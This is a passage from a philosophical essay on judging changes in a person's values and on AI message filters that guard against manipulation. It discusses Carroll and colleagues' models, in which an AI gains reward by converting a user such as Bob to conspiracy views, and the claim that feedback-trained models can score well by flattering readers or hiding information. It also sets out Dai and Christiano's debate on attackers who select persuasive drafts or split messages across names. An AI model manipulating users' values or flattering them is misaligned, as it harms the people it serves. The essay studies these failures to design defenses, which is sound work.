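Upbringing is the most common hard case. A small child determines almost none of the values she acquires and can't leave, so a strict reading of Ammann's criterion would make every upbringing illegitimate. Ammann knows this and wants to test her account on parenting and education. One repair is to judge an upbringing by whether it leaves the child able to question it later. But according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a tradition going back to Aristotle holds that moral education should shape desire through habit. Parents in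 that tradition may want their children to find some questions repellent.

Grief scores even lower on Ammann's criterion. A man whose wife dies does not choose his grief and can't stop it, and he may care about different things afterward. It would be odd to call his new values illegitimate when nobody has done anything to him. Ammann could limit her criterion to changes that some agent brings about, but then it would no longer cover a slide into an addiction that nobody designed.

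Religious conversion can be just as abrupt. In the New Testament, Saul is persecuting Christians when a light from heaven throws him to the ground on the road to Damascus and leaves him blind for three days. He then becomes a Christian missionary. He didn't sense the change coming and had no chance to slow it down, so on Ammann's criterion his case is closer to Elsa's than to Daniel's. The result of Christman's test depends on what caused the vision. If Saul learned that God had spoken to him, he would have no reason to disown his faith, but he might have one if he learned that he had suffered a seizure. An assistant applying the test would need a position on whether God speaks to people.

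Falling in love does better on control because it usually happens gradually, and either person can stop at each step. Decades later, they may have become people neither could have imagined. Finley's case is much the same, with small steps, no plan and a result nobody foresaw. The difference is that the platform earns money from Finley's attention. To tell the two cases apart on that basis, a filter has to cover the influencer's motives as well as the person's control.

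Medical treatment can change a person's values even when the person has been given no reason to change them. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient, Mr. B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. With his informed consent, surgeons implanted electrodes in a part of his brain involved in reward. Within six months his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild. Around then he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and from that day he listened only to Johnny Cash, although he had preferred the Rolling Stones and the Beatles for decades. When the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

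Mr. B. agreed to an operation for his illness, but he did not agree to the new taste for Johnny Cash's music that followed. The change was easy to reverse, since it disappeared when the current was switched off, but while the current was on he had no wish to reverse it. He liked his new self enough to call it "Mr. B. II". This is a single case, and Mantione and colleagues consider another explanation, that the music suited his new confidence. Under either explanation, he consented to the operation, could go back and approved of the result, but he did not come to prefer Cash for a reason. If this is a defect under the criterion, then an antidepressant that restores someone's interest in her family is also in doubt.

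Shocking but accurate footage is the opposite case. The film from Mara's plant would affect her all at once, and she could not choose to be unmoved by it. A filter that treated calm and gradual change as signs of legitimacy would hold back the film and deliver the rancher's letters. But the film gives her a reason, and once the shock has passed she can check it, discuss it and decide what to do. Ammann's criterion gives a more sensible result if it covers control over the whole change, including the weeks afterwards, and not just over the first reaction. That reading also helps with bereavement and conversion, but it means the filter can no longer judge an influence by the first reaction it provokes.

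### Whether the criterion is neutral

A trainer could apply Ammann's criterion without any opinion about meat, God or jazz, but the criterion still depends on a view of how people ought to acquire their convictions. A woman may believe something because her grandmother taught it to her, because she finds it in scripture or because she has given her word, and think that is the right reason to believe it. If the criterion most favors deliberate, revisable choices, it will rank her convictions below those of someone who worked out his own.

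Christman takes this objection seriously, although it applies to his own theory. He imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her marriage and her commitment to it. Her husband may be badly shaken, even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. Reflection can also be mistaken. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude, who is married, examines his feelings for his cousin Sue and concludes that they are merely a relative's friendly concern, although he is in love with her. Critics add that theories of this kind overvalue change and favour people of a certain temperament. A monk who vows obedience, for example, deliberately gives up much of his freedom to change course.

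A preference about methods can also favour particular conclusions. If an assistant admits closely argued essays and holds back emotional sermons, its principal will over time hear more of what essayists tend to believe, even if the assistant ignores the essays' conclusions. *Constructive Alignment* argues that no system which structures people's interactions is neutral. It adds that existing preferences may be products of unequal power, for example when a woman has learned from childhood to put her own needs last. A filter that takes her present values as the baseline, and applies high standards only to later influences, protects values formed by a process that might have failed those standards.

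One reply is to require only that nobody deceives or coerces the person and that she can leave. This standard doesn't require calm, explicit reflection or a prior inkling. A missionary and an atheist could not agree on a definition of moral progress, but both could accept this standard, since each has reason to fear the other's lies and threats, and neither has to approve of how the other forms beliefs. The standard still isn't perfectly neutral, because a community that forbids its members to leave will object to the exit condition, but it depends on far fewer disputed views.

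Adding conditions would protect people more but make agreement harder. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that people should have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, be able to refuse or exit, remain able to revise their ends, and help govern the systems that structure their choices. Paul's examples raise a problem for the requirement of understanding, and the monk may reject the requirement that his ends stay open to revision.

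The thin standard doesn't settle whether a true but one-sided letter is deception, or whether a family's threat to shun a daughter who leaves is coercion. Children have no real exit. Finley's case passes if being able to close the app counts as an exit, but fails if compulsive watching takes away the ability to use that exit. The standard does condemn what happened to Elsa, and it condemns the rancher's letters because the rancher doesn't exist. But it would have allowed the rival firm to have an AI write a dozen versions and send the one most likely to work, as long as the firm signed the letters, admitted what it wanted and kept to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones, so honesty might not have made the letters much less effective. People who agree on the thin standard can still disagree about whether Mara's assistant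 should deliver those letters.

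## Judging a change by whether the person would endorse it

Suppose the rival firm writes to Mara honestly and under its own name, and she sells after reading its letters all winter. One way to judge whether her assistant should have delivered the letters is to ask Mara whether she endorses the change, but her answer depends on when she is asked. In autumn she would have called the sale a betrayal of her father, but by spring she is glad of it.

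*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, which would have horrified her at the start.

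The judge could be the person before the change, the person at each moment during it, or the person afterwards. It could also be the person she would become through idealised deliberation, meaning reflection with enough time, information and freedom from pressure.

### Desires a person no longer has

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) uses his own life to test how much authority a person's earlier desires should have. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he thought no less of poetry. If people should give equal weight to all the desires they have during their lives, he still had a strong reason to write poems, which he expects most readers to find hard to believe. An assistant that had kept protecting his early ambition, by screening out whatever might interest him in philosophy,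 would have served a desire he no longer had.

Parfit's interest in becoming a poet faded. People also lose desires because they change their minds about what is worth wanting. They can then plausibly ignore the old desire, since it rested on a judgement they now reject. Parfit makes an exception for changes that the person regards as a corruption, such as a loss of ideals. A filter has to find those exceptions, but someone whom a manipulator has fully convinced won't report one. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, considers dementia, which can loosen a person's grip on what used to matter to her in a way that differs from both fading interest and a change of mind. Others must then decide whether her former values should guide the choices they make for her.

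Relying on the later self's judgment also has problems. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but predicts that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If his future values counted equally, he would have to think twice about signing a petition that might embarrass him in middle age. Parfit finds this indefensible, because the man would be giving values he considers worthless the same weight as values he considers justified. Parfit argues that a rational person gives priority to the values he accepts now. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because anyone who believes that a particular later view will be better justified has in effect already adopted it.

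Parfit's argument favours the present self as a guide to action, but it doesn't show that present values are more likely to be right, and he admits that such confidence can look arrogant. The present self is also a impractical basis for a filter because it keeps changing. An assistant that serves whatever values Mara currently has will serve the values the rival gave her as soon as the letters have worked.

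### A model in which values can change

Carroll and colleagues put these choices into mathematics. Researchers usually model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process, in which a system in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The rule that assigns rewards stays fixed. In the dynamic-reward version that Carroll and colleagues introduce, this rule can change, and the system's own actions can change it. The model has five parts:

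- *S*, the possible states of the outside world;
- *Θ*, the possible cognitive states of the person, where each state *θ* includes anything in her that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*, the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*;
- *R(s, a, s′; θ)*, the reward for that step as a person in cognitive state *θ* would evaluate it.

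A run of the model lasts for *H* steps, the horizon over which the system plans. Any *θ* can score any step, including one the person lived through in a different cognitive state, so these five parts don't determine what the system should do. The designer has to add an objective, *U*, that scores whole runs, and the choice of *U* determines which cognitive states' scores count.

In the main example the outside world never changes, and a man called Bob is in one of two cognitive states. He has either his natural values or the values of a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system can show him conspiracy material, which converts him or keeps him converted, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His evaluations of a single step are:

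| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's natural values | 10 | −100 |
| By Bob's altered values | −100 | 100 |

His natural values imply that the system should never show him the material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while his altered values imply that it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a model "normatively ambiguous" when, as here, no course of action is best by every set of values the person could come to have.

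### Scoring each moment by the values of that moment

It seems natural to score each step by the values Bob has at that step, since he is the one living through it. Bob starts with his natural values, so the first exposure costs 100. He is then a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure gains 100. Over *H* steps, constant exposure earns

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200,

while doing nothing earns 10*H*. With a horizon of two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and the system leaves Bob alone. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and the system converts him. It does the same at every longer horizon. Nobody instructed it to spread conspiracy theories, but a converted Bob is easier to please.

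Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, come close to this objective. Their reward is typically a click or another sign of engagement, which reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for models with two sets of values, no chance events and no way to reverse a change in values. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, influencing the person is optimal once the planning horizon is long enough.

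The totals show that Bob is better off converted only if a score of 100 from the altered Bob means as much as a score of 100 from the original one. A second example shows why this is doubtful. By a person's original values, inaction scores 5 and influence scores 0. By her altered values, inaction scores 25 and influence scores 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points, yet the system influences her at every step except the last, because she scores both options higher once altered.

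Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a penalty so large that converting him would never be worthwhile. But the altered Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the two would keep raising their numbers in response to each other without end.

### Scoring everything by the starting values

If the system scores every step by the values Bob had at the start, it gains nothing by making him easier to please. This protects Bob if he starts with his natural values. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the trainer recorded his values, constant exposure scores 100 per step, so the system keeps him as he is. If he loses the belief, the system will convert him back, because his new opinion doesn't affect the score. Recording his values again periodically may not help, because while the system keeps him converted, he will ask for more exposure.

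This objective locks in whatever values the person started with. Carroll and colleagues apply it to a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns to encourage them, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. A filter would have the same fault if a trainer scored it by the values Mara held on the day she installed it.

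Optimizing for a person's starting values can also turn them against those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's story into one about a reluctant poet called Derek. His greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would hate living as a poet. By his starting values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step at −10. Parfit only lost interest, whereas Derek would lose his ambition and also be miserable.

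### Eight choices of judge

The remaining simple option is to score the whole run by the values the person ends up with. Those values deserve some weight, since people often refine their views over time. But converting Bob also makes him approve of the conversion, so this objective favours converting him even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in the usual training of language models on human feedback, where people compare replies after reading them. A model can do well in these comparisons by flattering the reader or hiding information.

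They compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose values score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections carry no weight |
| Initial | Those she started with | The system locks them in, or pushes her into a life she hates |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the system | The system can't help her improve on that course, and may still push Derek into poetry |
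| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that step, provided her values develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic | Those she has at that step, with no planning beyond it | Influence that pays at once remains attractive, and the system becomes less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must choose the set, and serving it can still drive her away from it |
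| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each compared with inaction | Often only inaction passes |

The myopic objective removes the incentive to convert Bob, because converting him increases reward only from the third step, but it still rewards clickbait. Clickbait wins attention immediately and reduces trust later, and a system that plans one step ahead ignores the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from slow changes in what people want.

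All of these failures occur in toy examples whose numbers Carroll and colleagues chose. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real people. They also give the system information that a real filter would have to guess, namely every set of values a person might adopt and what would lead her to adopt each one.

### Improvement by every set of values

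ParetoUD is the cautious rule in the table, and Carroll and colleagues devised it themselves. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". Let *V(π; θ)* be the total reward that a policy *π* can expect to earn when cognitive state *θ* scores every step. The policy passes if

*V(π; θ)* ≥ *V(inaction; θ)* for every reachable *θ*,

where a state is reachable if some behaviour of the system could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on, meaning that none is at least as good by every set of values and better by one.

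The rule can permit influence. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor would rank staying stuck last, so the system may encourage either one. Bob's case is more typical. By his natural values, each exposure scores −100 where inaction would have scored 10, so every policy that ever converts him fails. The rule always permits at least one option, because inaction is compared with itself and ties, but often doing nothing is the only option that passes.

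The rule also gives a veto to values that only manipulation could produce. If some sequence of messages could turn Mara into a person who enjoys animal suffering, that person is reachable, so the system may not do anything that person would rank below inaction. A system that is better at manipulating people faces more of these vetoes.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that such caution makes alignment trivial. One of its own constraints is that the person, judging by the values she finally holds, must not be too dissatisfied with how things went compared with some readily available alternative. A system could easily satisfy this constraint by changing her values thoroughly enough, so the proposal adds others, including a cap on how far the system may move her values from a baseline.

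A filter then depends heavily on what counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues want a policy to improve on a world in which the system doesn't exist, but they admit that this baseline is hard to define in practice. In their clickbait example, they treat serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose inaction means what would happen if Mara had no assistant. Every message would reach her, so delivering everything counts as inaction, and blocking the invented rancher's letters is an action that must pass the test. One reachable Mara has come to treasure those letters, and by her values blocking them is worse. The assistant therefore has to deliver them, which lets the manipulator reach Mara. Now suppose inaction means delivering nothing. Delivering the film of conscious cattle is then the action that must pass, and if by Mara's present values the film only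 threatens her father's firm, the assistant has to block it, which keeps her values from changing. Comparing her life with and without one particular message has the same problem, because it applies the second definition to one message at a time. A baseline that leaves out only manipulative messages would work better, but the assistant would already have to know which messages are manipulative.

### The same numbers with a different story

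Changing the story can reverse a reader's opinion of what the system does to Bob. In Carroll and colleagues' retelling, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone, and she stays tired. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the nudges even for times when she will be tired and resent them.

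These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects, so the two models are mathematically identical. Yet many people who object to what happens to Bob would say that energised Diana is the better judge of her own interests. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a single right answer, it may be impossible to identify that answer from the mathematical structure. If a system might encounter either case, and the right policy is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, then any objective based only on the structure will be wrong in one of them.

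The conclusion depends on the second supposition, which Carroll and colleagues adopt only for the sake of argument. They rate leaving Diana alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since she may have every right to stay on the couch. A reader who would leave both people alone does not yet have a counterexample.

Mara's case is a sharper example. Suppose her numbers are the same as Bob's. By her present values, a quiet week scores 10 and a week with a message that turns her against her business scores −100. By her altered values, a quiet week scores −100 and another such message scores 100. The messages are unstaged films from her own plant in one version of the story and the rancher's letters in the other. A system that scores each week by her values in that week will send the messages in both versions if it plans more than two weeks ahead. A system that scores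 every week by her starting values will block them in both. No objective based on these numbers alone can admit the films and block the letters, because the model doesn't record that the cattle are real and the rancher isn't.

A modeller could add such facts by having the state record whether a sender has lied and having the objective penalise lies. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what a model leaves out, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in advance. In Mara's case, the sender's honesty is an obvious fact to include. But no version of her scores contains the decision that a false identity counts against a message and gruesome footage doesn't, so somebody still has to make it.

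The model also has no explicit place for a person's preferences about how she changes. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward function evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another. Mara could then say that she is willing to change her mind about cattle but not to let a competitor trick her into it. That would distinguish the films from the letters without relying on the trainer's opinion about meat. The suggestion works as long as the assistant goes by what Mara said before the letters, because afterward she might say she doesn't care who wrote them.

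### A judge with time and information

A change could be judged by what the person would endorse after idealised deliberation, a standard that doesn't depend on when the judgment is made. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. On this view, people can be mistaken about their own values even if there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. One man in the essay is devoted to the happiness of his puppy, which is really a simple robot without consciousness. Another is about to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save.

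The standard also handles Mara's post well. A fully informed Mara would presumably disown the rancher's letters, as she would under Christman's test, and would want the film whatever she decided about the business.

In the table of objectives, an ideal observer's values are a privileged set of values. The practical problem is that nobody can consult this observer. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth wanted the ideal observer to be omniscient. A trainer can't collect ratings from such a person and would have to predict them.

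A deeper difficulty is that the answer depends on how we idealize the person. The essay describes a hypothetical novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. He seems to need to read it to be fully informed. But his final values may also depend on the order in which he reads things, which the ideal of full information doesn't specify.

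Someone who had all the relevant information would also be very different from the person he started as. The essay imagines its narrator with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enhanced self's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors. He can't explain its appeal to the original narrator, who would prefer a field of happy puppies and can't tell whether he is hearing from a wiser version of himself or from an alien.

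The essay finds fault with three ways a designer could choose the procedure for idealising someone. The first is to look for a procedure that is best regardless of the person's own attitudes, but asking for empathy, or for calm rather than passion, already involves a value judgement. The second is to use the procedure she favours now, but she may be torn between several or favour one that leads her into a trap. The third is to use the procedure she would favour after idealisation. This is circular, and nearly any procedure can pass, since even a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will say that the brainwashing showed her what matters.

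The essay allows that most reasonable procedures might lead a given person to much the same place. Even if they don't fully agree, it adds, there may be patterns, since few of anyone's idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* treats the problem as a matter of degree, with a person's idealised values under-defined to the extent that small differences in how one specifies "perfectly wise and informed" would lead her to confident but very different conclusions. The rancher's letters would probably fail the test under almost any specification, because nearly all specifications would have Mara know who wrote them. The employee's argument that a livelihood doesn't justify an animal's pain is a harder case. One well-informed Mara might accept it and another reject it, depending on how much weight the specification gives to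 intuition and to consistency.

### People who reject the judge

Many people, like the devout man in Shlegeris's scenario, would refuse to let an idealised version of themselves judge their convictions. *On the limits of idealized values* acknowledges that some people would prefer to reflect in a way that settles certain beliefs early and never reopens them. Replying that they wouldn't choose that method if they were more idealised assumes the standard they reject.

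Parfit's argument suggests that their refusal need not be irrational. A woman who believed her idealised self would judge better would already defer to it. If she doesn't believe this, she learns only that someone with a different mind would disagree with her when she hears a forecast of its conclusions. She can learn from the reasons behind the forecast, if the assistant can explain them, but the forecast itself gives her little reason to change.

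Always respecting the refusal would be a mistake too. Elsa, whom a cult taught to venerate jazz, would also refuse to be judged by a version of herself who had never joined, and she would be just as sincere. An assistant that accepted every refusal would protect the cult's work. To override Elsa's refusal and respect the devout man's, it would need to know how each of them acquired their convictions, and it can't learn that from their refusals.

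Suppose Mara once promised her father that the plant would stay open, and she regards the promise as binding whatever else she learns. The assistant may predict that a calmer and better-informed Mara would release herself from it, and deliver the employee's letter for that reason. It would then be overriding the objections of Mara, who installed it, in favor of a hypothetical version of her that its trainer defined.

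## Detecting manipulation from the sender or the message

Mara's assistant has to judge a letter before she reads it, so it can't wait to see how her values change or ask her afterwards whether she endorses the change. It can examine who is writing, or predict what the letter will do to her. In 2021 Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about which could work, in the comments on Christiano's story about people losing control of the future to AI. Dai asked what kept the people in the story from driving one another mad with AI-written propaganda. Christiano replied that their AIs were still good enough to keep most of it away from them.

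Dai asked how people could protect themselves from manipulation without shutting out everyone but a few trusted people and machines. Christiano expected people to ignore strangers, and senders to put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that attacks would cost money even when they succeeded. He also expected automated systems to read most messages first and tell the recipient what each was intended to do. Dai thought this last defence mattered most, but couldn't see how it would work. He imagined telling his own AI to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some ideology and began to spread it, and to avoid raising any alarm. He asked how Christiano's filter would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation with Dai about right and wrong.

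### Modelling the sender

Dai himself suggested a possible answer. The filter could model what he would naturally say if no AI had manipulated him, and flag anything outside that range or on its fringes. This is meant for messages from people the recipient trusts. Mara can ignore a stranger, but she will listen to a friend who has been persuaded by an AI and sincerely passes on its message.

An unusual message is weak evidence by itself. For nineteen years Mara's employee has written to her about overtime and broken machinery, and now he sends a moral argument about animals. Suppose an uncompromised employee would send such a letter with probability 0.001 and a compromised one with probability 0.01, and that one employee in a hundred is compromised. The probability that this one is compromised is then

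(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

He is probably sincere, but a filter that blocked every one-in-a-thousand letter would block his. The rancher has no earlier character to depart from, and the AI that writes his letters can keep him consistent from the start. A filter that looked only for departures from character would therefore make both mistakes it was built to avoid, blocking the first man's letter and letting the rancher's through.

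The model also has to allow for people who change their minds by thinking, or by talking to others who are uncompromised. Dai doubts that a machine can learn this from examples. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. A machine may be able to learn to evaluate ideas, but there are few examples of people proposing new ones, and nobody can observe the gradual change. A model might agree with people on every question they have discussed so far and still go wrong on a new kind of question, which nobody would know to test.

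### Modelling the effect on the reader

Christiano said he had a different approach in mind. He would rather examine what a message does than guess whether its sender is malicious or compromised. His filter predicts how a message will affect the reader and checks whether that effect leads away from idealised deliberation.

He thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. An attacker who writes many drafts and sends the one he expects to work best is relying on a prediction that an equally sophisticated defender can also make. This partly answers Dai's older claim that attack is easier than defence, because the defender can use the attacker's own measure of success. But the filter needs more than this prediction, which can show that a letter will make Mara want to sell her plant but not that wanting to sell is a mistake.

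The other half is fairly easy for the film and, if the filter can find out who wrote them, for the rancher's letters. A fully informed Mara would want the film and disown the letters. To assess the employee's argument, the filter has to estimate what Mara would conclude about animals after ideal reflection, which is the question the letter raises.

Christiano's suggested remedies suit attacks with an identifiable fault. If a message leads the reader to a false belief, her AI can explain the error, and if it contains a threat, the AI can help her follow her preferred policy on threats. Dai worried about a conversation that reads like normal moral philosophy but in which an AI has chosen every turn to lead the reader to a fixed conclusion. It may well contain a false philosophical claim that neither the reader nor her AI can detect. Dai thinks they could detect it only if someone had first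 worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

### Why an attacker can't steer a well-informed AI

Christiano supported his position with a short argument about three quantities:

- *X* is the judgement Mara would reach through idealised deliberation;
- *X′* is the judgement she actually reaches, living where she does and reading what she reads;
- *X″* is her AI's best guess at *X* once it has observed *X′*, and the AI acts on this guess.

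An attacker sends a message *M* to distort *X′*, hoping that the distortion will carry through to *X″*.

Suppose the AI knows everything the attacker knows. Call that knowledge *K*, and let E[*X* | *K*] be the value of *X* that someone with this knowledge should expect on average. Christiano says his result is easy to derive, and one way to do it is

E[*X″* | *K*, *M*] = E[*X* | *K*, *M*] = E[*X* | *K*].

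The first equality holds because the attacker can't predict which way the AI's guess will move. If he could foresee a rise, the AI, knowing the same things, would have foreseen it too and already raised its guess. The second equality holds because the attacker chose *M* using only *K*, so *M* reveals nothing more about *X*, and because reading *M* doesn't change what ideal reflection would conclude. The final expression doesn't contain *M*, so the attacker should expect the same *X″* whichever message he sends.

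For example, let *X* be the weight that cattle's suffering deserves on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose Mara would have said 40 without the rancher. His letters add 20, so she now says 60. An AI that knows about the letters subtracts 20 and treats her answer as it would have treated a 40. Christiano adds that a predictable push makes *X′* less informative about *X*, but this is true only when the size of the push is uncertain, since the AI can subtract a known push without losing information. If the letters might have added anything from 10 to 30, the AI can't recover Mara's own view exactly and should give her answer less weight.

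The argument depends on several assumptions, and Christiano himself raised difficulties with the first three:

- Idealised deliberation has a definite result, which the message doesn't change. Nobody has defined the process, and Christiano thinks it is probably collective, in which case other people's messages are part of it.
- The AI treats Mara's judgement as evidence about *X*. An AI that defers to her has a different relationship to what she says.
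- The AI knows whatever the attacker knows, including what he knows about other people whose opinions bear on *X*.
- The AI knows that an attacker chose the message, and it draws the correct inferences from all this.

Even if every assumption holds, the result protects only the AI's estimate, and Mara still believes 60. If she is free to sell the plant, she will, unless the AI keeps the letters from her, persuades her that they misled her, or acts on its own estimate against her wishes. The attacker can't choose the direction in which *X″* moves, but he may be able to stop Mara from moving it by making her judgement useless as evidence. If he floods her with messages whose effects are hard to estimate, the AI will learn little from what she says and will fall back on what it believed before, much of which came from its trainer.

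### Catching a sender who selects his messages

Christiano then considered a simple version of Dai's attack. The attacker samples a few things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever pushes the reader furthest towards his conclusion. Any one of these messages could have come from an honest person. A reader who heard an ordinary sample of them would reach a view she endorsed, but the errors add up when the attacker always picks the most persuasive one.

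Suppose honest messages about the meat trade have independent effects on Mara's opinion, and these effects add up. Each effect follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a positive effect moves her towards selling. An attacker writes five such messages at a time and sends the one that pushes her most towards selling, which shifts her opinion by about 1.16 on average. A single shift of that size is unremarkable, since about one honest message in eight pushes her further in that direction. But over *n* messages, the attacker's average total shift grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation of honest totals grows only as √*n*.

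| Messages received | Attacker's average total | Standard deviation of honest totals | Attacker's total in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.65 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

After four messages, the average attacker's total is about 2.3 standard deviations from what chance predicts, which an honest sender would reach about once in a hundred times. Christiano expects the defence to work this way, with the filter at first unable to tell whether a message is persuasive by chance or through manipulation. After a few messages, it detects that the errors keep going in the same direction and treats the next such message as especially harmful.

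If the filter flags any sender whose four messages add up to that much, it will catch about half of these attackers. If ten of a thousand correspondents are attackers, it will flag about five of them and ten honest people. Waiting for more messages improves these figures, but Mara reads the messages in the meantime. An attacker can also send one message under each of four names, so that no single sender's record looks odd.

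The example assumes that the attacker perfectly predicts each draft's effect on Mara. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, picking the best of at least twelve drafts added only a few points to the shift in opinion, so real predictions are probably much weaker. Suppose the attacker's predictions correlate at 0.25 with the real effects. His messages then shift Mara by only 0.29 on average, and a filter based on her reactions takes 64 messages to reach the same 2.3 standard deviations. By then she has moved by 18.6, four times as far as the perfect attacker moved her before reaching the same level of suspicion. A filter with the attacker's own predictor can check the predicted effects instead. These still average 1.16 standard deviations above the honest level, because he chose the messages for their predicted effect, so four messages are again enough. Christiano's assumption that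 the defender is as sophisticated as the attacker therefore makes a large practical difference.

Now suppose that giving up the business is the right conclusion, and that honest arguments about it also shift Mara by 1.16 on average, so the filter measures the same average drift as before. If the filter's baseline for honest messages is still 0, it will flag sincere people who are arguing for the right conclusion. A baseline of 0 is correct only if the honest arguments for and against the meat trade balance. Someone who thinks the trade is an atrocity will deny that they do, so 0 is not a neutral choice. To set the baseline correctly, the filter's designers would first have to judge how strong the honest case is.

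Christiano saw that the defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but not whether a message persuades because someone selected it or because good reasoning leads that way. Only the attacker has seen the drafts he threw away. Christiano thinks this limitation can matter only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the reader and her AI don't, or when the AI defers to a process that includes those other people. If the AI could assess the argument for itself, it wouldn't need to infer anything from the drift.

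The two cases do differ in how much the messages vary. The largest of five draws has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw, so the attacker's messages are suspiciously similar in strength. It would take perhaps twenty messages to detect this with any confidence. An attacker who can write hundreds of drafts can remove this difference by picking a mixture of strong and weak messages that matches what honest people would send if his conclusion were true.

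### The cost to honest senders

Economic theory suggests that imitation of this kind is the attacker's best strategy. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a sender who has a large set of genuine observations and can withhold any of them from the person he wants to persuade. The sender does best by submitting a selection that looks like the complete data of someone whose situation better supports his case. Suppose a rival firm has 120 genuine inspection records from Mara's plant, 60 of which record a failure. At a really bad plant, three quarters of the records would be failures. By leaving out 40 clean records, the firm can submit 80 records with 60 failures, just as an honest inspector would if he had 80 records from a really bad plant and submitted them all.

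In Gao's model, selective senders can mislead the recipient because she doesn't know how many observations they started with. If she did, she would notice that some were missing. Mara's filter similarly lacks information about discarded drafts. Honest senders with a good case but little data meet scepticism even though they disclose everything, because the recipient can't distinguish them from people imitating them. The recipient's beliefs can be right on average, as in Christiano's argument, and still be unfair to the honest inspector every time.

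The distrust can be far out of proportion to the amount of abuse. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a proposer who privately sees several workable policies and puts one forward, and a responder who can't always evaluate it. In their main example there are eight policies, and the responder can judge the proposal for herself one time in four. About 84% of proposals benefit both sides, yet the responder accepts only 34%. Her caution is reasonable because, if she always accepted what she couldn't evaluate, the proposer would favour himself so often that accepting would leave her worse off.

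If the proposer let chance pick the policy instead of choosing it himself, his average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03. Mara's employee would similarly gain if he could prove that he wrote only one letter and sent it. But a machine can now produce a hundred versions of any letter, so a filter that accounts for this may reasonably treat his letter as suspect whether or not he used one. As the number of policies in the example grows without limit, almost every proposal benefits both sides, but acceptance falls to 25%, which is how often the responder can judge for herself.

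In the model, a responder who can evaluate a policy knows for certain whether it benefits her, but in Mara's situation even a careful reader of the employee's letter may be unsure whether accepting it would be an improvement. Ali and colleagues also find that both sides can gain when the responder is able to evaluate proposals more often, mainly because she then accepts more of them. This suggests that improving a filter's ability to assess arguments on their merits would help honest senders more than improving its ability to detect suspicious patterns.

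### What filters could do to moral discussion

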